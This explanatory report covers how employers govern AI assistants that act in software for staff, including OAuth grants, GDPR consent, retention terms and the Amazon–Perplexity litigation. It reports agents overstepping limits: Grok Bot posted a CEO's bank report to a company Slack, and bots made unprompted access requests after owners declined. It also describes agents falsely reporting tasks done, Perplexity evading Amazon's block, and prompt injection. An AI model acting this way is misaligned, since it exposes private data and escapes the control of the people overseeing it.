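# How organisations oversee AI assistants that act for employees across software

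## What are these assistants, and how do they reach an employee's work?

An AI assistant at work is a general AI system that reads an employee's open content and can act in software for that employee. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, it can click, type, save and send. Each step it takes on the employee's behalf, such as sending a message or changing a record, is a *delegated action*. A *delegation* is the grant of authority under which it acts, with a scope and a duration. In practice, a delegation is often little more than a sentence the employee types in a chat box, and the wording of that sentence sets its scope.

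An accounts clerk might ask an assistant to reconcile November's supplier invoices. The assistant would search the clerk's email for the invoices and read them, then sign in to two suppliers' portals, fetch the monthly statements and compare them with the invoices. It would then update the accounting system and post a summary to the finance team's chat. Vendors advertise nearly the same use. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026), a product director for Google's Chrome Enterprise, offers finance teams relief from "portal hopping" with an agent that logs in to several billing platforms and reconciles the PDF invoices.

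The parties include the clerk, the employer and the assistant's vendor. The employer acts through an *administrator*, the person who sets the organisation's policy for a piece of software. The vendor runs the service and writes its terms, but other companies may supply the models. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, notes that employees can pick models from OpenAI or Anthropic inside Microsoft's Copilot.

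The operators of the sites the assistant acts on, here the two portals, may not know that software is doing the clicking. Anthropic explains in its guidance for organisations that when Claude works through a browser on the employee's machine, site operators see traffic from that device.

The people who write to an employee have the least say in whether an assistant reads their messages. The supplier's credit controller who emailed the clerk in November did not install the assistant. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Business* release notes a plugin that can read and search iMessage, SMS and RCS conversations on a Mac, including what other people wrote, and can also send messages.

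### The read-and-act cycle

The assistant works in a loop. Software collects what is on the page and passes it to a model with the employee's request. The model returns an action, such as clicking a button, typing text or opening an address. The software carries out the action, then collects the updated page. The loop runs until the model marks the task as finished, a safeguard halts it, or the employee steps in.

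Microsoft describes the loop on its help page for Browse with Copilot, the feature that lets Copilot operate the Edge browser. Copilot takes screenshots of the pages it visits, and selects, scrolls and types on them as a person would. It can work in the current tab or open a new one, and it has access to the other tabs open in the same window. It can also use the browser's cookies, the small files in which a browser keeps its *session*, or signed-in state, with a website. If the clerk has already signed in to a supplier's portal, Copilot arrives there signed in as the clerk. Microsoft advises anyone who dislikes this to delete all cookies first or start with a new browser profile, but this helps little when every site in the task needs a sign-in.

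Microsoft also states that all actions run locally in the browser, but this describes only where the clicks happen. When Chrome's equivalent launched in January, 9to5Google (2026) reported that its actions happen on the device while the model runs in the cloud, so any information the model needs must leave the device. Copilot's screenshots stay with the conversation history for up to 30 days unless the user deletes the conversation sooner.

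The assistant can read a page's text as well as screenshots. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the permissions that its browser extension requests, two of which enable most of the cycle. The "scripting" permission lets Claude read the text of a page, and the "debugger" permission lets it control the browser, including pressing buttons, typing and taking screenshots. Page text can include words that a person looking at the screen would not notice. This allows *prompt injection*, in which the assistant treats text in the content it reads as an instruction.

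On a supplier's portal, the loop might begin with a screenshot of a list of statements. The model returns a click on the one for November, which shows a total of 4,310, while the clerk's ledger has 4,130. The model chooses its next step based on that difference, perhaps searching the email for a credit note or correcting the ledger. If the model misread the total, it would base that step and each later one on the error. Mistakes can also occur at the end of the loop. Google's list of possible mistakes in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* includes confirming that a task is done when it is not.

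Products differ in when they pause for the user. Gemini in Chrome shows a plan and begins when the user presses a button. It is designed to ask again before sending a communication or submitting a form, and it may hand the tab back to the user for the last step of a payment. Claude's side panel in Chrome starts in a mode that lets it work continuously and pause only when something needs approval. The *approval mode* is the setting that determines which actions need a person's agreement.

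### Four routes to the work

What an assistant can see and do depends a good deal on how it connects to the employee's software. The product descriptions below are based on what the makers said in autumn and early December 2026.

Gemini in Chrome sits in a browser side panel next to the page. When the employee opens it, Chrome shares the current tab by default, and the employee can share up to ten more, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*. If the page is a Google Doc, Gemini may read the entire document directly from the employee's Workspace account, including parts the tab doesn't display.

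Gemini acts through a separate feature, *auto browse*, which reaches the same sites as the employee, including those where the employee is already signed in. The sites do not have to be linked beforehand, and Gemini chooses which ones to use. If a session has expired, Gemini can, with permission, have Google Password Manager fill in the login without revealing the password to the model. Copilot in Edge has no access to saved passwords, so the clerk would have to take over at the login page. An extension such as Claude in Chrome gives much the same reach to a vendor that does not make the browser. This route is limited to the browser, so it cannot reach an accounting package installed on the clerk's computer.

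OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app can operate other programs on an employee's computer. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes three plugins: one for a browser inside the app, one for the employee's regular Chrome, including its logged-in sessions, and one, named Computer, that reads and operates other desktop programs. On a Mac, Computer needs the Screen Recording permission to see the screen and the Accessibility permission to work the controls.

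The app also takes "Appshots", which capture the frontmost window and any text the program makes available. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, on Windows that text can extend beyond the visible area. An optional feature called Computer History retains past activity from chosen apps and sites, so that ChatGPT can find, say, yesterday's planning document. It is off by default, and OpenAI tells users to pause it during sensitive communications unless the people involved have agreed, which leaves the employee to ask them.

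Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop app, can work with local files and runs its code in an isolated virtual machine on the employee's computer. In November 2026, Cowork tasks on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans could not control the desktop itself, but Anthropic was gradually introducing this ability through a newer version of the app.

**The office suite.** Microsoft Copilot works where an employee's mail, calendar, chats and files are already stored, so it needs nothing open on the screen. A layer called Work IQ selects the material relevant to a request. Spataro puts Microsoft 365 at more than 19.5 exabytes, and each week customers add 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files. Copilot's Chat mode answers questions, and its Cowork mode carries out whole workflows. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) gives the example of finance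 staff using Cowork to pull forecasts from several workbooks into a memo for the board. The clerk's task starts with an email and ends with a chat message, and Copilot can reach both.

A **connector** is a link that lets an assistant read or change data in another service through that service's programming interface. The assistant sends a structured request, such as "find messages from this sender", and receives data without using a page or screenshot. ChatGPT has connectors, which OpenAI calls apps, for Google Drive, SharePoint, Teams and Outlook. The employee's existing Google or Microsoft permissions still apply to the data they return.

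Because a connector offers named operations, software can in principle tell whether an operation reads or writes data before it runs. This is much harder when the assistant clicks on a screen. In practice, it depends on the connector labelling its operations. Cowork exempts read-only operations from approval only where the connector marks them as read-only, and Anthropic notes that most custom connectors do not.

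A connector can also serve several employees through one account. Since 29 September 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise teams have been able to run recurring tasks over a shared connection, so teammates don't each have to link their own account. The connected account determines what the task can access, regardless of who requested it.

One request can use several routes, and the clerk's probably would:

| Step in the invoice task | Likely route | What the assistant reads | Delegated action | Others affected |
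|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the invoices | Office suite or connector | Email and attachments | None beyond the search | Suppliers' staff who wrote the emails |
| Fetch the statements | Browser, through the clerk's sessions | Two supplier portals | Signing in, downloading | The portals' operators |
| Update the ledger | Browser, desktop app or connector | Accounting records | Changing entries | The employer, its auditors |
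| Report the result | Office suite or connector | The team's chat | Posting in the clerk's name | Colleagues in the chat |

An employee may not know whether the assistant worked through a connector or a browser. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could once reach only the software its connectors covered. *Copilot Cowork browser use* (Nopanen, 2026) describes an August 2026 test of a feature that removes this limit. When a task needs a website, Cowork opens a hidden Edge tab and works there with the employee's own sign-ins, while the employee stays in the chat and follows progress in a side panel. The feature was off by default. An organisation that turns it on adds browser access to a product it may have assessed as an office-suite tool.

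### From separate browsers to the software already on the desk

A little over a year earlier, it seemed likely that such an assistant would be built into a new browser. OpenAI launched one, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025. Its agent mode could open tabs and click through tasks on sites where the user had signed in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not download files, run code in the browser, install extensions, or access other apps or the file system. Users could also run it logged out, so that it could not act as them on websites.

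OpenAI gave users about 30 days' notice that it was closing its Atlas browser, which was due to stop working on 9 August 2026. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, reported that it had lasted ten months. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The change extended the assistant's reach, because the desktop app supports downloads and its Computer plugin operates other programs, which Atlas's agent could not do.

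Google and Microsoft already had browsers on office computers and put their assistants in them. Microsoft brought Copilot Mode to Edge for Business in November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Google launched auto browse in January 2026, at first for consumers. Its *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* list the feature as available to some non-enterprise users. A May copy of Google's *Gemini in Chrome* help page still excluded the managed accounts that employers run, but by 4 August Berschadski was writing about employees who use auto browse. *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reported on 4 December that Google was extending it to subscribers on a cheaper plan in the United States and India. Some employees will therefore have first encountered auto browse at home.

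Microsoft has two features that do similar things in the Edge browser, but in December they were at different stages of release. Microsoft (2026) put agentic browsing with Copilot into limited preview for businesses in May, and in early December still described Browse with Copilot at work as a preview for organisations that had opted in. Copilot Cowork can also visit websites and act across several pages from Edge's side pane. It is generally available, with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and charges by usage, according to 快科技's *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026), a Chinese news report from Microsoft's November conference, Ignite. Copilot may therefore still act on websites in an organisation whose administrator declined the preview.

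The other two vendors' assistants work in software made by other companies. OpenAI added a ChatGPT sidebar for Word in September 2026, and later that month added an @ChatGPT account that staff can address in Slack and Teams. Anthropic offers Cowork on every paid plan. Employees can use it through the desktop app, the Chrome extension and, where their organisation allows it, sessions on Anthropic's servers that continue after they close their laptops.

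### Why ordinary controls fit badly

Office security is designed mostly for people and for programs with fixed tasks. A person at a keyboard signs in, works at human speed and may well balk at a strange request. A program with a fixed task, such as a script that imports bank statements every night, has its own account and a short list of permissions. It takes the same steps each time, so somebody can test it before it runs. The clerk's assistant has the clerk's access, but nobody wrote down its steps beforehand.

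The mismatch begins at sign-in. A password and a code from a phone show that the clerk was present at nine o'clock, but not who made a click at ten, because the session is still open and the assistant is using it. The clerk's working pace also no longer limits how much gets done. Google's most expensive consumer plan allows up to 200 multi-step requests a day, far more than anyone could supervise by watching the tab.

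Vendors say the assistant can do no more than the employee can, which is a reasonable limit. Berschadski promises that an agent in Chrome cannot access data that its employee may not open or export. But the clerk's permissions are much wider than the task of reconciling invoices requires. The clerk may be able to change a supplier's bank details or email the whole ledger to an outside address, and the employer tolerates this because it trusts that particular person not to. Chrome is meant to narrow this gap by confining the agent to sites relevant to the task. That helps, but software decides which sites are relevant anew for each task, and an administrator cannot inspect those limits in advance as they could inspect the script's list of permissions.

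Controls on data rely on recognising when it moves. A *sensitivity label* is a mark on a file or message that specifies how software may handle it. *Data loss prevention* (DLP) uses rules to detect sensitive data and block or record its movement, typically when someone uploads a file or pastes text. These controls may miss an assistant that reads a contract in one tab and types a paraphrase into another, without moving a file or copying a sentence. Google and Microsoft have begun to apply DLP rules to their assistants. Network filters also have gaps. For example, the limits that an organisation sets on outgoing connections in Cowork do not cover Claude's web search or Claude in Chrome.

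An *audit log* records who did what, to which resource and when, for later examination. Larger organisations feed these logs into a *SIEM* (security information and event management) system, which gathers logs from many sources for security staff. If the assistant worked through the clerk's session, the accounting system's log would normally show the clerk's name. Chrome's browsing history marks the pages that Gemini visited, but a supplier's portal receives ordinary traffic from the clerk's laptop, with no such mark to record.

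Giving the assistant an *agent identity*, its own identifier separate from the employee's account, would make it possible to tell their actions apart in a log. Parts of this are becoming available. 快科技 reports a preview, for customers with Microsoft's E5 licence, in which agents from Microsoft or other providers work in separate browser windows under the organisation's existing identity and security policies. For browser agents generally, Microsoft's *The enterprise browser for secure AI at work*, updated after Ignite, lists the ability to see and govern them across Microsoft's identity and management tools under "What's Next" and calls it a "vision".

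## Whose consent is needed before an assistant reads and acts?

Suppose the accounts clerk connects a new assistant to the work mailbox. A screen lists what the assistant will be able to do, the clerk clicks "Allow", and the assistant starts work. Only the clerk has agreed to this, although the agreement of others also matters. The employer is responsible for what the mailbox holds and may not have authorised anyone to expose it to this vendor. The supplier's credit controller and the colleagues copied into the thread do not know that an assistant is reading their messages. The assistant next goes to the supplier's portal, whose terms may forbid automated access.

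Some vendors separate the employee's permission from the employer's. Twin, an agent that staff message in Slack, can check a company's bank balances and send transfers. Slash's *How to Connect Twin to Your Slack Workspace*, last updated in May 2026, describes two stages. An administrator or owner installs Twin once for the business, and then each employee links a personal Slack account to a Slash login. Twin acts with the permissions of whoever is messaging it. Neither stage involves the customers and suppliers whose payments Twin can look up.

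### What the click grants

Most such connections use OAuth, the standard that lets a service give an app access to someone's account without sharing the password. When the clerk presses "connect", the assistant sends the browser to Microsoft's or Google's sign-in page. After the clerk signs in, a consent screen names the app and lists the permissions it requests, called *scopes*. For a Microsoft mailbox, these might be "Read your mail", "Send mail as you" and "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". The last permission allows the assistant to keep working when the clerk is away.

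Once the clerk accepts, Microsoft sends the assistant's vendor a one-time code, which the vendor's server exchanges for two tokens. The assistant attaches the *access token* to every request, and the mail service checks it and answers any request within the scopes. This token also identifies the app, which matters when someone later asks whose action it was. When the access token expires, the vendor's server uses the *refresh token* to get a new one without another click from the clerk.

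Under the defaults Microsoft documented in 2025, an access token lasted 60 to 90 minutes and a refresh token 90 days. But each use of the refresh token produced a new one, so an assistant that checked the mailbox weekly could stay connected indefinitely. Google's access tokens lasted about an hour, and its refresh tokens generally had no end date but lapsed after six months without use.

The clerk can withdraw the grant on the account's page of connected apps, and an administrator can remove the app for everyone. Deleting the assistant from the laptop usually leaves the grant in place. After a withdrawal, the vendor can't get new access tokens, but one it already holds may work until it expires. The vendor also keeps any email it has already copied, unless its terms or the law require deletion.

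Whether the employer has any part in this depends on a setting. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, a guide from a British consultancy, quotes Microsoft's documentation to the effect that employees can, by default, let an app into their own mailbox. An administrator can change this in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, which has three options:

- employees may not consent to any app
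- employees may consent only to apps from verified publishers that ask for permissions the organisation has marked as low-risk
- employees may consent to any app

Heaton recommends the second for most small firms, together with Microsoft's admin consent workflow, which forwards an employee's request for an unapproved app to a named person. In Google Workspace, an administrator can restrict Gmail and Drive to apps the organisation trusts. The restriction also cuts off untrusted apps that employees have already connected, so Heaton advises reviewing existing connections first.

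Administrator consent can also widen access. In Entra, an administrator can accept an app's permissions for the whole organisation, after which employees no longer see a consent screen for them. Some permissions always need an administrator's consent, such as reading every mailbox in the company without any employee signed in, so a single administrator can give an app access to everyone's mail.

These settings govern only apps that request access through OAuth. Heaton lists other ways to gain access, including saved passwords, long-lived access keys that the employee creates, and laptop software that can read whatever the employee sees. An assistant that uses the clerk's browser session needs no separate token for the mailbox and brings up no consent screen. An organisation could therefore require approval for every app and still have an assistant reading its mail in a browser tab. Heaton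 also warns that a complete ban mostly leads people to forward work email to personal accounts. He gives no figures, and his firm sells reviews of this kind, but the claim is plausible because the workaround is easy.

### Why a grant outlasts its purpose

A scope specifies a kind of data and an operation on it, and does not include the reason for access. The clerk wanted help with November's invoices, but the scope covers every message in the mailbox, including a disciplinary letter from 2019 and whatever arrives next year. EU law requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes, but the mail service cannot check the purpose because the token does not contain it.

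Some grants are narrower. Google offers a Drive scope that limits an app to the files a person opens or creates with it, and a 2023 extension to OAuth lets an app request permission for a single action, such as one payment of a stated amount. Neither is much use to an assistant marketed as able to answer any question about a person's mailbox.

The case of Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, shows what can happen when an assistant has several broad permissions at once. Mac described in Business Insider in October 2026 how he had set up a personal "CFO" agent in Grok Bot, an assistant from SpaceX's AI division, to send him a monthly report on his own bank accounts. According to Heaton's summary, the agent had read-only access, and Mac told it to send the report only to him, through a chat named "My Personal Exec Team" that he shared with his agents. On its first monthly run,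 the agent posted the report to his company's Slack, in a channel called "Exec-team". The report showed Mac's personal balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month. His head of product messaged him, thinking he had meant to post the company's balance.

The leak happened without an attack. Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all his agents shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) traces the leak to the agents' use of a single cloud computer. Sharing is part of the product's appeal. According to eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer*, several bots can work in parallel and exchange context, with one coordinating specialists for inboxes, expenses and recruiting.

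Mac's read-only limit worked in that the agent moved no money. But it could not stop the agent from using a different connection, which allowed writing, to repeat what it had read. When people approve a bank connection on one day and Slack on another, no screen shows them what the two make possible together. Mac later disconnected everything: Google, calendars, banking and payments.

Private information leaked into work, and Mac, as chief executive, could agree on the company's behalf as well as his own. An employer has more to fear from a leak in the other direction, such as an employee's agent copying a customer's details from the work mailbox into a family group chat. The same shared connections would allow this, and the employer might never find out.

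An assistant can also use a grant when nobody has asked it for anything. Heaton reports a test by NewCore, which sells a control point for AI agents and had given Grok Bot to its own staff. In five days NewCore counted 31 requests that two of the bots made unprompted by their owners, in some cases after the owner had closed the laptop. The bots tried to reach calendars, email, Slack, GitHub and Notion. One owner had declined a morning check-in four times, but that bot still made its requests. The bots reached no data, because NewCore held every request for approval and nobody approved any.

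Two bots at one company that sells the remedy are weak evidence of how common this behaviour is. The vendor did not dispute the behaviour, though. It told NewCore that background check-ins were a built-in feature, and on 12 November it added a setting that lets administrators turn them off, though they remain on by default. All 31 requests were attempts to read, but the same connections can also be used to send email and change calendar entries.

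### Why an employee's agreement is seldom valid consent in the EU

The "consent" on an OAuth screen differs from consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Clicking the OAuth button gives software technical access to data. Under the GDPR, consent is one of six legal bases for handling personal data, and it is valid only if the person gives it freely, for a specific purpose and with adequate information, and can withdraw it without being disadvantaged.

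Employees can rarely give consent freely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fear of the consequences. It concludes that for most data handling at work, the legal basis "cannot and should not be" the employees' consent. The Board allows exceptions, such as when a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office. The employer may ask the staff who sit there for consent, because those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere and are not penalised. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office also warns employers in its guidance that their power over staff can make consent the wrong basis.

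An optional assistant might pass the film-crew test if people could decline it without being disadvantaged, but that becomes hard to arrange once a team's deadlines are based on everyone using one.

Employers therefore look to other bases. The employment contract covers only processing that is necessary to perform it, such as paying wages, and the clerk can reconcile invoices without the assistant. Legal obligations cover tasks like keeping tax records, but the law does not usually require employers to use an assistant for them. That leaves most private employers with *legitimate interests*, while public authorities generally rely on their public tasks. In its *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*, the Board's predecessor accepted that employers may rely on legitimate interests if the processing is necessary and proportionate and they take steps to protect employees.

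The Board set out the test's three parts in draft guidelines in 2024. The interest must be lawful and real. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would serve reasonably well. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest being pursued. In the clerk's case, faster reconciliation is clearly a real interest. Necessity is harder to show, because an assistant that reads a shared folder of invoices might do the job as well as one that reads the whole mailbox. An employer that relies on this basis therefore has a legal reason to prefer narrower access than the usual mail scope gives. The employer must also tell employees about the processing and consider their objections. National employment law may add conditions, and using the assistant to watch staff would need a separate justification.

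### People who were never asked

The clerk cannot consent on behalf of the credit controller. Under EU law the employer will usually rely on legitimate interests here too, and much depends on what the credit controller could reasonably expect. An employer can point out that spam filters and search indexes have processed her emails for years without her agreement. She can answer that a spam filter does not combine her message with others, draw conclusions about her and then write to somebody. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, and the answer probably depends on what the assistant is allowed to do with her message.

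The GDPR gives people whose data an assistant reads a right to be informed and a right to object, but not a veto. The employer must tell them how it uses their data, usually in a privacy notice. If the data came from someone else, as when a colleague's email discusses them, the employer must inform them within a month, unless that would take disproportionate effort. In practice, they get a paragraph on a website they have no reason to visit, and they are unlikely to object to an assistant they have never heard of. Their protection therefore depends mostly on how carefully the employer limits the assistant's access.

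Organisations need more than a legitimate interest to process some messages. If a sender mentions that she will be away for chemotherapy, the email contains health data, which the GDPR bars organisations from processing unless one of a short list of further conditions applies. A permission scope that covers "your mail" includes that email as well as ordinary ones such as invoices.

Encryption does not settle whose consent is needed either, because it protects a message in transit but not once it is open on a device that an assistant can read. Ma (2026) reports in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* that Muse, Meta's AI agent, reminded a Meta employee on her personal phone to answer a message her sister had sent on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Her sister had no part in whatever the employee had agreed to. Shared accounts raise the same problem. Rosanna Bellini, an assistant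 professor, warns in NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts* that linking a joint or custodial account can expose a spouse's or child's finances without their consent.

People may mind an assistant contacting them, as well as one reading their messages. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, where many staff connect their ChatGPT to Slack. Brockman wrote that people there really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the coworker asked. This is one executive's impression, but he had little commercial reason to offer it. An employer could address some of the objection by requiring employees to make such requests themselves.

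### Whether a website may refuse the assistant

A website's operator, unlike the credit controller, can enforce a refusal. Amazon has tried to do so, in court and by technical means, against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user.

Amazon told Perplexity that it did not permit Perplexity's agent in its store. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that evaded it. Perplexity also declined to have the agent identify itself to Amazon's site. Amazon sued in November 2025. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), it argued that trespassing with code was no more lawful than trespassing with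 a lockpick. Perplexity called the legal threats bullying.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

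Perplexity argued on appeal that the injunction would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their own users choose to install (summarised in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, 2026). The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, filed a brief supporting Amazon. Mozilla and others joined the EFF's brief supporting Perplexity (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026).

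The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. It noted that a wider reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for browsing with AI.

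The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and a footnote leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a private contract. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun to block Muse, showing its users a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had accepted as customers. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's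 launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment details. A few days later, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

The August ruling is less reassuring for employers than it was for Perplexity. If the user accesses the site, a breach of the site's terms may well be the user's breach, or that of the company that holds the account. A supplier that objects to automation can suspend the account without suing anyone, perhaps in the week the clerk has to close the books. The ruling also applies more clearly to some assistants than to others. Claude in Chrome and Copilot in Edge work through the employee's browser, much as Comet does. Grok Bot runs on a cloud computer, and the court did not decide what happens when a vendor's machine contacts the site directly.

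Who ought to decide is a separate question from what the law now says. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, treat it as a problem of property rights. They suggest that a user who may do something by hand might also have a right to choose an automated proxy to do it. They define this right narrowly, so that it covers only how the account is used. The user can revoke the delegation, and the proxy acts as the user's representative, not as a new account holder. It can do nothing the user may not do.

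Zhang and Xu argue against leaving the decision to the site because of what economists call hold-up. Users put effort into building workflows, and vendors into adapting an assistant to a site. If the site can then shut the assistant out, it can demand a share of the gains. Users and vendors expect this, so they invest too little. Zhang and Xu model the division of gains with the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution across all the orders in which the parties could join. With three parties, if the user and the vendor could secure an extra €60 without the site's agreement, each of them would receive €10 more and the site would receive €20 less. A protected right to delegate increases what the user and vendor can secure without the site, which gives them more reason to invest.

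But a careless assistant can harm others besides the vendor. Automated visits can overload a site, weaken its fraud detection and expose other people's data, so Zhang and Xu also reject an unconditional right of access. They propose *certified delegation*: a site could not turn away an assistant merely for being automated if the assistant met verifiable standards for authorisation, revocation, auditing, request rates and data minimisation. The site could still exclude assistants that did not meet them. Simulations by Zhang and Xu favour this arrangement, but they chose the parameter values and present the results as illustrations, not as estimates of any real dispute. The model also supports leaving control with the site where privacy or the security of its systems matters most. On that reasoning, a payroll portal would have a stronger claim to refuse an assistant than a parcel-tracking page.

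The model includes the user, the vendor and the platform, but not the employer. In an office, the person who clicks is often not the account holder. If the supplier opened the account on its portal for the company, then by Zhang and Xu's definition the right to delegate belongs to the company, and the clerk could not exercise it without the company's authority.

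## Where does the content go, and which boundaries hold?

The clerk signs in to a supplier's portal with the company's authority, opens the November statement and asks Claude, in Chrome's side panel, to reconcile it with the ledger. The statement shows an account number, a balance of 4,310, and the credit controller's name and direct phone number. In this example, the employer has Anthropic's Enterprise plan and lets Cowork run in the cloud. The terms below are those the vendors published in autumn and early December 2026, except where another date appears.

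### The path of one page

Before the clerk opens the side panel, only the supplier's servers and the clerk's browser hold the statement, and the portal's terms govern its use. Claude then takes a screenshot of the tab. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that everything visible in the tab becomes part of the conversation, so the conversation now includes the credit controller's phone number as well as the balance. The guide also strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, open work accounts with sensitive company data, or work on sites that contain other people's personal information. That advice would rule out much of the office work vendors sell these assistants for, including the clerk's task.

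Anthropic receives the screenshot as a supplier to the employer, under its commercial terms and a data processing addendum. It uses several cloud companies' computers and, according to its *Where are your servers located?*, may by default send the work to the US, Europe, Asia or Australia, but it stores the data in the US. Some Enterprise customers who pay by usage can keep *inference*, the model's processing of a request, inside the US, which adds 10% to the price of using recent models. According to Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*, that setting doesn't cover storage or connected services. A European employer gains little from it, since its data is stored in the US either way.

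Anthropic saves the session to the clerk's history, and the clerk can reopen it on other devices. By default, Anthropic keeps an Enterprise customer's data indefinitely. An organisation can set a retention period of 30 days or more for chats, as Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* explains. The period restarts whenever someone opens the chat, and a chat inside a project lasts as long as the project does. Projects in Cowork also have their own memory, so a detail from November's statement may reappear in December's work. If the clerk had run Cowork locally, the history would be on the laptop, Anthropic's standard retention rules would not apply to it, and administrators could not delete it centrally.

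Anthropic may hold another copy for safety purposes. An automated check screens Claude's actions before they run, and Anthropic can keep the latest screenshot as part of its record of that check. The safety guide doesn't specify how long. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Some copies may therefore remain after 30 days even if the employer sets a 30-day limit.

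Some customers have a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the vendor stores no prompts or outputs except as needed to comply with the law or prevent misuse. This would not help the clerk, because Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* places Enterprise chat and Cowork under standard retention. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has also required most zero-retention customers to accept 30 days' storage if they want to use its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's staff cannot read these conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in some cases, such as after an automated flag.

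OpenAI has tried to avoid this trade-off. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system, which OpenAI was testing in August, that looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. The customer can keep the underlying data on its own infrastructure or let OpenAI store it, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

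To finish the task, Claude changes the ledger and posts a summary in the finance team's chat. The companies that run the accounting system and the chat then also hold parts of the statement, on their own servers and under their own contracts with the employer. Anthropic's retention settings don't affect those copies. If the clerk deletes the Claude conversation, Anthropic clears it from its back-end storage within 30 days, but the summary stays in the team's chat.

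The statement takes a shorter path when it arrives as an email attachment and Copilot reads it in Outlook. Microsoft applies the same contractual terms to Copilot's prompts and responses as to a customer's email and files. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* adds that the company processes Copilot Chat inside the Microsoft 365 service boundary and does not use the content to train the underlying models.

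When an employee picks a Claude model inside Copilot, Anthropic again handles the data, but under a different contract. It acts as a *subprocessor*, a company that handles data on Microsoft's behalf, and Microsoft's product terms and data protection addendum apply. The same model can therefore process the same statement under two sets of terms, depending on which window the clerk opened it in.

Microsoft at first left Claude models out of its EU Data Boundary, its commitment to keep European customers' data in the region, and turned them off by default in the EU and the UK. Lamanna (2026) announced on 5 November, in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, that the models would move inside the boundary. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reports that Microsoft will turn them on by default on 9 December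 unless an administrator has disabled the setting, so an administrator who does nothing will have agreed to a new subprocessor.

### File permissions and oversharing

The oldest boundary is the list of people who may open a file. It also applies to Copilot, so a clerk cannot use the assistant to read a payroll folder they don't have permission to open.

The weakness is that many employees have permission to view far more than anyone intended. In a TikTok sketch posted on 1 December, an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help with her goals for the first quarter. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan for her job ending in February. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, traces the real problem to sites shared with the whole company, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years.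 Microsoft lists oversharing among the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

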